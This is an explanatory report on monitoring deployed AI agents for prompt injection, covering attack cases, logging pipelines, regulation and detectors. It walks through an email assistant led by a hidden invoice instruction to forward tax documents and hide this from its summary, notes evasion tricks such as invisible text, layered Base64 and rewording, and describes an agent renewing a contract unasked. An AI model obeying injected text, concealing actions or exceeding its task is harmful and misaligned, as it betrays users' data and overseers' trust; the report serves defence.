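# Monitoring deployed AI systems for prompt injection and updating defences from threat intelligence

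## What prompt injection is and why deployed systems are monitored for it

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or operator's. A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what should come next, one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. The operator is the company or person who builds a product around the model and offers it to users. Operators steer the model with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the software places before the user's text. These instructions cover what the product is for, what it must refuse and what tone to take.

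Many of these products are now agents, which are language models that work in a loop, calling tools and reading the results until they finish a task. A tool call is a request by the model to run an outside function, such as sending an email or reading a file. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. That result may well contain words that a stranger wrote.

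In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing. For example, a customer might try to talk a car dealer's chatbot into an enormous discount. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the system reads while working, such as a web page, email or tool result. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing chatbot, among other systems. Their central observation was that when an application fetches outside text for a model to read, processing that text comes close to running a stranger's code. They also listed ways to get the text to the model: planting it on a page that a search will find, emailing it to the victim's assistant, hiding it on a page where people cannot see it, or tricking users into pasting it themselves. The distinction between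 direct and indirect injection matters for monitoring, though some researchers drop it, because in the indirect case the user is innocent and usually doesn't know an attack is under way.

### The invoice example

The example below involves an email assistant that can search a mailbox, open messages and send mail. It extends a hypothetical case in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

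1. The user asks the assistant to summarise the unread invoices.
2. The assistant makes a tool call that searches the mailbox, and gets back a list of six messages.
3. It opens them one by one. Five are ordinary. The sixth comes from an unknown sender and looks like an invoice, but its text also contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address.
4. The model treats the instruction as part of its job and makes a tool call that searches the mailbox for tax documents.
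5. It makes another tool call, which sends the documents to the outside address.
6. It gives the user a neat summary of six invoices and leaves out the forwarding.

The attack text arrives at step 3, and the assistant's behaviour first goes wrong at step 4. The harm happens at step 5, after which nobody can reliably get the documents back. A monitor therefore has little time to act, and the user can't help because they see only step 6.

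Step 6 is realistic. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people attacked agents built on 13 models in 41 scenarios. A successful attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action, and in most scenarios it also had to leave no clue in the agent's final answer. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one scenario similar to the invoice example, a fake marketing email led an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary of urgent mail.

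Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for attacks confined to a single turn. The attackers could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which tool call they were trying to provoke, which real attackers mostly do not. Most of the models also ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the rates may not carry over to the products people use. In those products too, a clean final answer is little evidence that no injection succeeded, because the signs of an attack are in the tool calls. The logs of those calls are too long for most users to check by eye.

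### Why prevention is incomplete

It is hard to make a model ignore instructions found in invoices because the software joins the system prompt, the user's request and the opened emails into a single stream of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of it. The software can label where an email begins and ends, but the labels are tokens too, and nothing in this mechanism prevents the model from following instructions in the text between them.

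Prompt injection looks very similar to SQL injection, an attack security engineers have seen before. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a website's search box, for example, and the site pastes them into a query that the database then runs. The cure is the parameterised query, in which the developer fixes the query beforehand and leaves slots for the values, and the database engine never interprets anything in a slot as a command. Prompt injection does not yet have an equivalent cure.

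In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the best-known argument against waiting, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, called the comparison between the two attacks dangerous. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because databases handle commands and data differently, and engineers can enforce that separation. A language model has no such separation and only predicts the next token. Developers can try to detect injections, train the model to rank some instructions above others, or mark which passages are data, but all of these methods impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

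David C proposes a different comparison, with the "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that somebody with lower privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so operators should work to make attacks rarer and less damaging, and manage the residual risk. A system that cannot tolerate that risk may be a poor use of a language model.

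This argument is based on how current models work and is not a proof, and the NCSC post says only that full mitigation may never come. The seventeenfold gap between the best and worst models in the competition suggests that a model can become much harder to fool without having any hard boundary inside it. Even a low attack success rate leaves an opening for persistent attackers, because successes in the competition kept accumulating roughly in line with attempts, with no sign of levelling off, and an attacker who works by email can easily try again. OpenAI considers the problem unlikely ever to be fully solved, and Gavish (2026) says much the same for Google in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. Adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence, have also broken published defences that once reported an attack success rate of zero.

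### Designs that limit what an injected agent can do

If an attacker can sometimes fool the model, it makes sense to limit what a fooled model can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. In CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, the model writes a small program from the user's request alone, before it reads any email. The program then runs as written, and models without tools process the untrusted text. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the other half of the design, a policy layer outside the model that checks tool calls according to where their data came from. In the invoice example, the program would have steps for finding, reading and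 summarising invoices but none for sending mail, so the instruction at step 3 would fail. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler rule of thumb. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The email assistant has all three. Its operator could let it read mail from trusted senders only, keep it away from private data, or hold every outgoing message to an unfamiliar address until the user approves it. Under the rule, an agent that needs all three should not run unsupervised.

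These limits hold even after the model has accepted the attacker's instruction, which is why the NCSC post puts them ahead of filters. Operators who adopt them still need monitoring, because many attacks get past them. A fixed program stops an invoice from adding a step, but the invoice can still corrupt an existing one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this in their own example, where a poisoned calendar entry cannot change the recipient of an email to the user's boss but can change its content. Similarly, a poisoned invoice could put a false account number into the summary. The user would then pay the attacker by hand, and none of the tool calls would look wrong.

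Policies can also block legitimate actions and allow harmful ones. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) examine a CaMeL rule that requires the recipient of a money transfer to come from the user. The rule blocks a legitimate request to pay a bill when the payee's details are in the bill itself. But it allows a repayment to a friend even if the agent took the amount from a web page that an attacker had altered, because it doesn't restrict the amount. They also argue more broadly that fixed plans break. If a billing service retires the address at which programs query it, an agent that cannot revise its plan will repeat the failed call forever, but allowing revisions lets outside text back into the agent's planning. This is a position paper and reports no measurements of these problems. It does note that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a popular set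 of test tasks for agents, require such revision, so good scores there are weak evidence of how well fixed plans handle less predictable work.

The rule of two also has weaknesses. Meta acknowledges that users may approve a warning without reading it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) covers a talk by Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, who said that researchers have already shown attacks that work with only two of the properties present. Many agents have no such architecture. A vendor-sponsored article in SC Media in 2026 claimed that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL. The source has an interest in selling alternatives, but wide adoption would be surprising.

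A limit that blocks a tool call also produces a record of the attempt. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls can reveal one in its early stages. Operators will miss this warning if they block the calls but never check the log.

### Three kinds of behavioural deviation

Monitoring a live system means comparing what it does with some standard. A behavioural deviation is an output or action that departs from the user's task, the operator's rules or the system's usual pattern, and these three standards often conflict. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that tests before release are not enough because they mostly run in controlled settings, real use is far more varied, and a model may behave differently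 when given the same input twice.

Departure from the user's task is the most direct sign of injection, but also the hardest to write down as a rule. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent that notices the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor may be on the approved list and the amount within the limit, so every technical check passes. But nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract, and permission to use the payment tool doesn't make this payment part of its task.

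An action can also serve the task while breaking the operator's rules. Xiang and colleagues describe a developer who asks a coding agent to look into a bug report. The report's steps for reproducing the bug include a command that downloads and runs a script. Running the command is arguably what the developer asked for, but it breaks any sensible rule against executing unknown code from the internet, and an attacker may have written the report to get the agent to run it.

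Monitors can identify unusual behaviour by comparing it with a baseline, the measured normal behaviour of the system. If an assistant that has never sent mail to a new address while summarising invoices does so, the action stands out even if no rule forbids it. An assistant that opens three hundred messages because its user has just returned from a long holiday also stands out, but its behaviour is harmless. Unusual behaviour is therefore worth investigating but is only weak evidence of an attack. Missing an attack because it looks normal is a worse error. Email assistants routinely mark messages as read, so a baseline would probably have missed the attack in the competition that hid a contract deadline this way. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's normal work.

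Forwarding the tax documents at step 5 is not part of the task and would be unusual for most users. It breaks the operator's rules only if those rules cover outside recipients.

All of these deviations can happen without an attacker. No one planted an instruction for the agent that tried to renew the subscription; it inferred that renewal would help. Models vary from run to run, and a system's behaviour can drift as its inputs change. A detector that looks only at actions can flag that the assistant did something it was not asked to do, but an investigator then has to read back through the session to find out whether an instruction in an email, for example, caused it. The action usually has to be stopped before the cause is known. OpenAI therefore defines an agent incident as a failure or misuse that creates or could plausibly create an unauthorised effect, whatever the cause.

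### The fast loop and the slow loop

Operators defend against injection on two timescales. The fast loop monitors live sessions. Software records what the assistant reads and does, detectors score the record for signs of injection, and a high enough score raises an alert or halts the session. In the invoice example, the fast loop may have only seconds to act between step 3, when the text arrives, and step 5, when the documents leave. If it misses that window, it can still limit the damage by stopping further actions and withdrawing the assistant's access. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Fogel advises that monitoring has to run as fast as the agents themselves, because an attack can unfold in minutes or hours and a person reading logs the next morning will be too late.

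In the slow loop, the operator learns of new attacks and changes the defences. It learns of them from researchers, other companies' incidents, its own attempts to break its system and whatever the fast loop has caught. It responds with new detectors, tighter rules and retrained models. OpenAI described one such cycle for the agent in its Atlas browser. An automated attacker found a new class of injections, and the company then trained the model against them, strengthened the safeguards around it and shipped the update. OpenAI calls this a rapid response loop, and it is fast for a software release, though it takes far longer than a two-minute session.

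Each loop makes up for a weakness in the other. The fast loop catches only what its detectors and baselines can recognise, so a new kind of attack may go unnoticed for weeks, until a customer complains or a researcher publishes. The slow loop can't help a user whose documents are being stolen now, and without records from live sessions, the operator's staff have to guess which attacks their users face. Suppose the staff find that the sixth invoice hid its instruction in text too small for a person to see. Blocking the sender would take a minute but stop only that sender. Updating the detectors to look for text that people cannot see would take longer, but could also catch the next attacker who hides an instruction the same way.

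## What a monitoring pipeline records

The operator's staff can find the hidden instruction in the sixth invoice only if software saved the text the assistant read during the session. They need a trace, which is an ordered record of one session's requests, content read, model outputs, tool calls and results. A gap in the trace weakens both live monitoring and later investigation.

### From the running agent to a searchable store

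Monitoring starts with code that developers add to the agent's software. The code writes an entry whenever the user sends a request, the model returns an output or a tool runs. Each entry has a start time, an end time and the details of the event. The code has to save text exactly as the model receives it. If it saves only the visible part of an email, the record will be missing any white text on a white background, even though the model read it.

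Labelling adds the session, the user, the software version and the provenance of each piece of text (where it came from and who could have written it), so that staff can search by them later. For example, the sender's address is available when the software fetches an email, but this provenance is lost once the email is part of the model's input, unless the code has already recorded it.

The entries then have to leave the machine where the agent runs. Programs usually send them in batches, because waiting for each one to arrive would slow the agent. A batch sent every thirty seconds may arrive after the tax documents have gone, so a detector meant to block actions has to run alongside the agent rather than read from the store. Sending entries quickly also protects them, because an agent that can run commands on its own machine could follow an attacker's instruction to delete a log file kept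 there.

The store is a database that staff can search by session, time, tool or address. Since it contains private mail, the operator needs rules about who can read what. For example, an engineer looking into slow responses needs the timings but not the invoices. The store should also record who reads it.

### What each field establishes

Judging whether an action departed from the user's task requires a record of the user's request, which also helps to show whether an injection was direct or indirect.

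The record of each session should include the system prompt and model version, because both change often. Staff who rerun a session from March with today's model and system prompt may learn little about why it went wrong. The record should also include the descriptions of the available tools, since the model reads them and an outside supplier could plant instructions there.

The content the agent read is usually the largest part of a trace, and in an indirect injection it contains the attack. Staff can't rely on fetching it again, because a web page can change after the visit or show agents a different version from the one people see. Knowing where the content came from narrows the search for whoever wrote it, to one likely author for a message from a stranger but perhaps forty for a shared document.

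A monitoring pipeline needs to record the arguments and results of each tool call. An email assistant sends mail routinely, and only the recipient and attachments show that a particular message was used to steal data. For failed calls, the pipeline also needs to record the reason for the failure, to distinguish a mistyped address from a message that a policy blocked.

If the assistant asked the user for approval, the trace should contain the exact question, the answer and the time between them. The model may have written the question itself, and a model following injected instructions can describe data theft as a routine reply. An approval that comes half a second after the question suggests the user didn't read the question.

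Some agents also save notes to a memory that later sessions read. A poisoned email on Monday can then cause a theft on Thursday, in a session that contains no suspicious email. An investigator can connect the two only if the traces record each write to memory, the session that made it and each later read.

The pipeline records outbound connections, including their destinations and the amount of data sent, because tool calls don't show all of them. For example, a coding agent might make one tool call to run a script, which then contacts an attacker's server without another tool call.

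For the invoice example, a full trace would look roughly like this:

| Step | Time | Event | Recorded content | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:00 | User request | Summarise the unread invoices | Signed-in user |
| 2 | 0:03 | Tool call: search mailbox | Argument: unread invoices. Result: six messages | Call from model, result from mail server |
| 3 | 0:06 to 0:40 | Tool calls: open message, six times | Full text of each. The sixth contains an instruction to forward tax documents | Five known suppliers, one unknown outside sender |
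| 4 | 0:45 | Tool call: search mailbox | Argument: tax documents. Result: three files | Call from model, result from mail server |
| 5 | 0:51 | Tool call: send message | Recipient: an outside address. Three attachments. Result: sent. Approval: none requested | Call from model |
| 6 | 0:58 | Final answer | Summary of six invoices, no mention of the sent message | Model |

The outside address at step 5 doesn't appear in the user's request. It first appears in the sixth message, and that match is the best evidence in the trace that the email caused the theft. It isn't proof, because the order of events doesn't establish the cause. An attacker could also have the model assemble the address from fragments, which would leave no exact match.

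### How much text to keep

The NCSC's advice tends towards extensive logging. David C recommends that operators work out how an attacker might corrupt the system, what the attacker would want and what normal operation looks like, and log enough to identify suspicious activity. The logs could include the model's full input and output, its tool use and its calls to other programs.

The advice to watch failed calls as well is based on the assumption that attackers need several tries. Most attempts in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran failed, but an attack can fail without producing a failed call. If the model ignores an injected instruction in an invoice, the only sign of the attempt is the invoice's text. Attackers can also practise on their own accounts, where a company that only uses the product will never see the failures. Recording full inputs therefore gives earlier warning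 than recording failed calls alone, but it costs much more.

Much recording software keeps far less unless developers change its settings. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines shared formats for recording what programs do. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives standard names to the parts of a trace, so that a company can search records from several products in the same way. A span is the record of one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. Every span for a model call must include the operation and the model's provider, plus an error type if the call failed and a conversation identifier if one is available. Separate fields hold the model the application requested and the one that answered, because a request for "gpt-4" may go to a particular dated version.

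Recording the system prompt, messages, tool arguments and tool results is optional, and OpenTelemetry tells makers of recording software to leave it off by default because storage is expensive, regulations may restrict the data, and user data may need different access rules from operational data. With these defaults, the invoice trace would contain only a search, six opened messages, another search and a sent message without its recipient, all of which is normal for an email assistant.

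Developers who want to record the text can write it directly into the spans. OpenTelemetry considers this suitable when the volume is manageable and the store meets any privacy rules, as in testing before release. For production systems with sensitive data or high volumes, it recommends keeping the text in a separate store and putting a reference in the span. A separate store also helps when developers keep only a fraction of spans to save money, a common practice called sampling. Sampling works well for measuring speed but can discard the only evidence of a rare attack. Under the conventions, software that supports a separate store should send the text there even when it discards the span. The conventions do not yet define a common way to write the references.

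They also have no field on these spans for user approvals or for who could have written a text. The recommended minimum for a retrieved document is an identifier and a relevance score. Operators who want to record provenance have to add their own fields.

The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, reported in May that they remained in "Development" status with no public timetable for a stable version. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, adds that the project moved them to a separate repository in June and had made no official release there by 21 August. According to Greptime, version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools. OpenTelemetry also told makers of existing software to keep producing the older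 format by default. A company can therefore end up with records in both formats, and a detection rule that looks only for the new name will miss the older ones without raising an error. Wang sensibly advises operators to settle on one version and test their systems against it.

### Where recording can happen

Developers can put the recording code in the application, which includes the software that runs the agent's loop. They can also record at a model gateway, a server through which a company's applications send requests to models, or at a proxy between the agent and its tools. The operating system and network equipment can keep records too.

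| Place | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Application | User's request, provenance, approvals, memory, tool calls | Events the developers didn't cover; actions of scripts the agent starts |
| Model gateway | Text sent to the model and its replies, model version | Whether a requested tool call ran; approvals; model calls that bypass the gateway |
| Tool proxy | Arguments, results and refusals for calls that pass through it | User's request; text from other sources; tools inside the application |
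| Host and network | Commands, file changes, connection destinations and volumes | The task and the text behind an action; the contents of encrypted traffic |

A gateway can capture the user's request and the opened emails because applications commonly resend the conversation with each model call. In the invoice example, the gateway would record the attack text and the model's request to send the documents, but not whether the message went out. The tool proxy would record the sent message, but not whether the user had asked for it. The network record would show a connection to the usual mail provider, as it would during normal use.

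Wang, whose employer TrueFoundry sells a gateway, says that a gateway alone doesn't give a complete trace of an agent, because planning, retrieval and local tools may not pass through it. An operator that can record in only one place should choose the application, where the request, provenance and approvals are available. But the record then depends on the software the attacker is trying to manipulate. Host and network records are a useful check because they are harder for a manipulated agent to falsify, provided it doesn't control the software that makes them.

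Combining these records requires a shared identifier that travels with each request. The MCP conventions define how to pass one from the agent to a tool server, though Wang cautions that not every MCP product does so. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure as a barrier to monitoring. They also cite research on why groups of agents are especially difficult to monitor. Because messages take time to travel, no recorder can capture every agent's state at the same instant. An investigator may then be unsure which of two agents acted first.

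### Agents run by an outside vendor

A company that buys an email assistant as a finished service controls neither the application nor the gateway. Its own mail system may show that the assistant's account opened six messages and sent one, but the vendor holds the user's request, the model's input and the system prompt. One participant in the workshops behind the NIST report said of third-party applications that "we just don't have visibility into what they will do with our data". Rao and colleagues quote such remarks anonymously and don't measure how common the problem is.

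The vendor holds the full trace but may not know, for example, whether the outside address belongs to the customer's accountant. Sharing information would help both sides, but Rao and colleagues cite legal obstacles. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot share without consent, and privacy commitments to business customers may also prevent sharing.

A customer is best placed to ask for traces before signing the contract. It should ask which fields it can export, how quickly they arrive and how long the vendor keeps them, since an export may not include the text. Wang describes a setting in TrueFoundry's product that removes inputs and outputs from exported records and leaves token counts, timings and model details. This protects privacy, but those records could not show what the sixth invoice contained. An employer has even less information when staff use AI services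 through personal accounts. Rao and colleagues report that organisations often don't know who is using which system.

### Private data, storage and attack text in the logs

A full trace of the invoice session contains copies of six invoices, with their account numbers, and possibly the tax documents. An attacker who gets into the trace store could steal every user's private mail at once, without using prompt injection. Storing the text separately from the timings and tool names limits how many staff can read it, but an attacker could still steal it.

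Operators can remove personal details before saving a trace, and OpenTelemetry lets their code alter the text at that stage. Removing every email address would also remove the recipient that reveals the attack. It is better to replace each address with a token computed from it with a secret key, so that the same address always gets the same token. Staff can then see that the recipient at step 5 matches an address in the sixth message. This doesn't make the record anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity can help outsiders identify its user. Cutting off the end of long messages is also risky, because an attacker can put the instruction there.

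The storage a session needs grows faster than the session's length if the recorder saves every model input in full. Suppose the invoice session takes ten model calls and each adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation. The first input is then 1,000 tokens long and the tenth is 10,000, so the recorder saves 55,000 tokens, although only 10,000 are new. In general, *n* calls that each add *k* tokens produce *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens of saved input. Saving each message once and referring to it afterwards reduces this to *kn*.

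Keeping traces for a long time lets staff look for attacks that nobody recognised when they happened, but the privacy risk grows with every month of mail stored. One compromise is to delete most of the text after a few months and keep the timings, tool names and coded addresses for longer. Staff could still search for a known recipient but would lose the wording of the attack.

Attack text is still dangerous once it is in the store. If an analyst asks a language model to summarise the day's alerts, the model reads the instruction in the sixth invoice, and the attacker gets a second chance against a system that may have access to many users' records. The model that reads traces should therefore be unable to send anything out or change the store, and its operator should monitor it like any other agent. People who read logs face a simpler risk, which is that a viewer that displays an email as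 a formatted page may load images from the attacker's server or show a clickable link. The viewer should show the content as plain text instead. Staff who paste the invoice into a support ticket can also pass the attack on to any assistant that reads tickets.

### What laws and standards require

The EU AI Act has the most specific duties, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the amended text. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and support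 monitoring, both by the provider after the system goes on the market and by the organisations that use it. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, says otherwise. Article 17 requires providers to run a post-market monitoring system, which collects evidence about how a product behaves in use. Article 13 gives customers of outside vendors some help by requiring the instructions to describe, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

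The Act doesn't specify which events an agent should log, and it sets a minimum list only for one category of biometric system. A provider might argue that it complies by logging tool calls but not the text the agent read. That argument is harder to sustain under Article 15, which requires resilience against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use or outputs. This includes measures to detect and respond to attacks where appropriate. The article covers inputs designed to make a model err, but it doesn't name prompt injection.

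The logging duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, replacing 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. An assistant that ranks job applicants is probably high-risk, but one that summarises invoices probably is not.

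The UK's code of practice for AI cyber security is voluntary and doesn't depend on the EU's risk classes. The European standards body ETSI built on the code when it wrote its own standard, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. That standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), covers deployed AI systems generally and lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set them apart from ordinary software. The last two principles in its maintenance phase cover regular security updates and monitoring the system's behaviour. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. It has no legal force by itself, but a customer can write it into a contract, and a companion ETSI document covers how to assess whether a system conforms.

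In the United States, NIST based the March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The report sets out problems for others to solve and imposes no duties. Workshop participants said they had no standards for judging their monitoring, and that it was often unclear what to monitor and how.

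## Detecting an injection in the text or inside the model

In the invoice example, the attack text reaches the email assistant at step 3, before the assistant has done anything wrong. A detector is any component that scores text, actions or internal states for signs of injection. A detector that works at this point can prevent the attack instead of limiting the damage. It could check the text of the sixth invoice, the numbers inside the model after it reads the invoice, or the reasoning that many models write before their next tool call.

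The true positive rate is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Most detectors give each case a score and flag those that score above a threshold chosen by the operator. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Researchers also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

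### Preparing the text

Like the trace, a text detector needs the text exactly as the model receives it, including white text and zero-width characters. Software may then remove the invisible characters and decode any passages in Base64, an encoding that turns data into ordinary letters and digits. Attackers can encode a passage several times, so developers have to decide how many layers to decode. Checking both the original and the decoded text is safer, since each may contain evidence that the other lacks.

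Detection also depends on the format in which an agent receives a web page. A browsing agent may receive it as HTML (the page's source code), as Markdown (a simpler text format) or as an accessibility tree (the outline that screen readers use). *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested detection on all three. Every version contained the whole injection, yet the share of attacks detected was about 14 to 16 percentage points lower on Markdown. Of the attacks that the open model GPT-OSS detected in at least one version, it detected 18% in only one. Operators should therefore test a detector on the format their agent reads.

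Small classifiers can read only a limited amount of text at once. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen detectors with limits ranging from 512 to 2,048 tokens. Software splits a longer document into pieces and scores each one. The pieces should overlap, because a cut through the middle of an instruction could leave two halves that both look harmless. Scoring more pieces also produces more false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, it will flag a harmless document of 20 pieces about 18% of the time. Errors within one document are probably correlated, so the real figure may be lower, but it will usually be above 1%.

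### Matching phrases

The simplest text detector searches the prepared text for a list of wording patterns common in attacks, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions, and returns any passage that matches. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of open-source detectors that Meta uses in its own products. Developers can add patterns to the set as regular expressions, a compact notation for describing families of strings. Matching takes little compute, and an analyst can see exactly why a pattern matched.

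A pattern list is also easy to evade. An attacker can reword the command, translate it or politely ask for the tax documents to go to "our accountant", a request that contains no suspicious phrase. A list can also miss a known phrase by accident. Liu could not rely on exact matching to find attacks planted for the test, because AgentDojo, the set of simulated agent tasks, adds line breaks to long text when it formats a tool's output. Pattern lists are best for blocking the exact wording of a reported attack while the operator works on a broader defence.

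### Small trained classifiers

To train a classifier, developers collect texts labelled as attacks or as harmless and adjust a small language model until its scores separate the two groups. The trained classifier converts a new passage into a list of numbers that represents the whole passage, then turns that list into a score between 0 and 1. An attacker can make it give a wrong score but can't make it do anything else, because it has no tools and writes no text.

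Prompt Guard 2, the classifier in LlamaFirewall, comes in two sizes, 86M and 22M, named after their approximate number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) in millions. Both use DeBERTa, a family of models that analyse text but don't generate it. The first Prompt Guard was designed to flag any text that might redirect an agent, but it raised too many false alarms because it had no access to the user's request. Meta therefore narrowed Prompt Guard 2 to explicit techniques, such as commands to override instructions or text that imitates the markers separating parts of a model's input. Meta also changed how the classifier divides text into tokens, so that extra spaces and broken words are less likely to hide a phrase, and added a training penalty to reduce overconfident errors on unfamiliar harmless text.

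In Meta's private English test, at a false positive rate of 1%, the 86M version caught 97.5% of attacks, the 22M version 88.7%, and the first Prompt Guard only 21.2%. The 86M version took 92 milliseconds to check 512 tokens, and the 22M version took 19. The first Prompt Guard had a slightly higher AUROC than the 86M version, 0.987 against 0.98. AUROC covers every threshold, including those that raise too many false alarms to be usable, so a detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks at a threshold an operator could use.

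That test used direct attacks. Chennabasappa and colleagues also replayed recorded AgentDojo sessions containing indirect attacks, and the 86M version cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 7.5%. The agents' task completion rate fell only slightly, from 47.7% to 47.0%. All of these attacks used one template, which Meta acknowledges is a narrow sample.

Liu's comparison is a useful independent check. Liu ran, without a language model, the tool calls that solve each task in AgentDojo and τ-bench, so the results were certain to be harmless. τ-bench simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline. Liu then planted attacks in the data, ran the calls again and scored the outputs that changed. The comparison also included BIPIA, an older collection of attacks in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. The last three columns below give the true positive rate with the threshold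 set for 1% false positives.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged at default threshold | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which explains its success there. It had also seen most of the attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Inside tool results, it caught those no more often than instructions it had never seen (52.1% against 55.8%). Horizon-Labs's training data didn't overlap with any of the tests, but it included inputs resembling an agent's. Liu concludes that a detector works on text whose form resembles its training data, so a good score on a public test is weak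 evidence that it will protect an agent that reads other kinds of text. All three detectors may do worse in practice, because Liu didn't test adaptive attacks.

In one false alarm, PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to the two-word confirmation a tool returned after a routine password change. An agent that dropped every flagged result would have failed 60% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. False positive rates carried over between the two agent tests, so an operator can learn something about them from someone else's measurements. The operator can get a better estimate by testing the detector on its own harmless tool results, which requires no attack examples.

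Microsoft offers a classifier called Prompt Shields as a service but keeps its design secret, so outsiders can only test it. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.988 for Prompt Shields and 0.974 for the first Prompt Guard. On a harder private set of about 13,000 cases, with long documents, several languages and subtle wording, Prompt Shields scored 0.959 and Prompt Guard 0.728. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, and the training data for Prompt Shields resembled the harder set. The paper gives no true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate, so the comparison has the same weakness as Meta's AUROC figures.

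Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes how classifiers fit into a finished product. When a user asks Gemini, Google's assistant, about their mail or files, classifiers check the content first. The software removes any items that contain malicious instructions and answers from the rest, or blocks the answer if all of them do. In the invoice example, the user would get a summary of five invoices and a notice about the sixth. The post gives no error rates.

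### False alarms on text about injection

If a company's security team emails staff a warning that quotes a recent attack, a classifier that has learned to associate the quoted words with attacks may keep the email out of everyone's summaries. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a test called NotInject to measure this kind of error. They ranked words by how much more common they were in attacks than in ordinary requests, and had a language model and three human reviewers discard the irrelevant ones. The same model then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of the remaining words. In a typical example, a programmer asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning in their code.

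The first Prompt Guard flagged over 99% of these sentences. ProtectAI v2, another open classifier, flagged 43%, and GPT-4o, a general language model, flagged 13%. Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer than 1%, but a detector can avoid false alarms by flagging almost nothing, and Llama Guard 3 caught only 28% of the attacks in Li and Liu's other tests.

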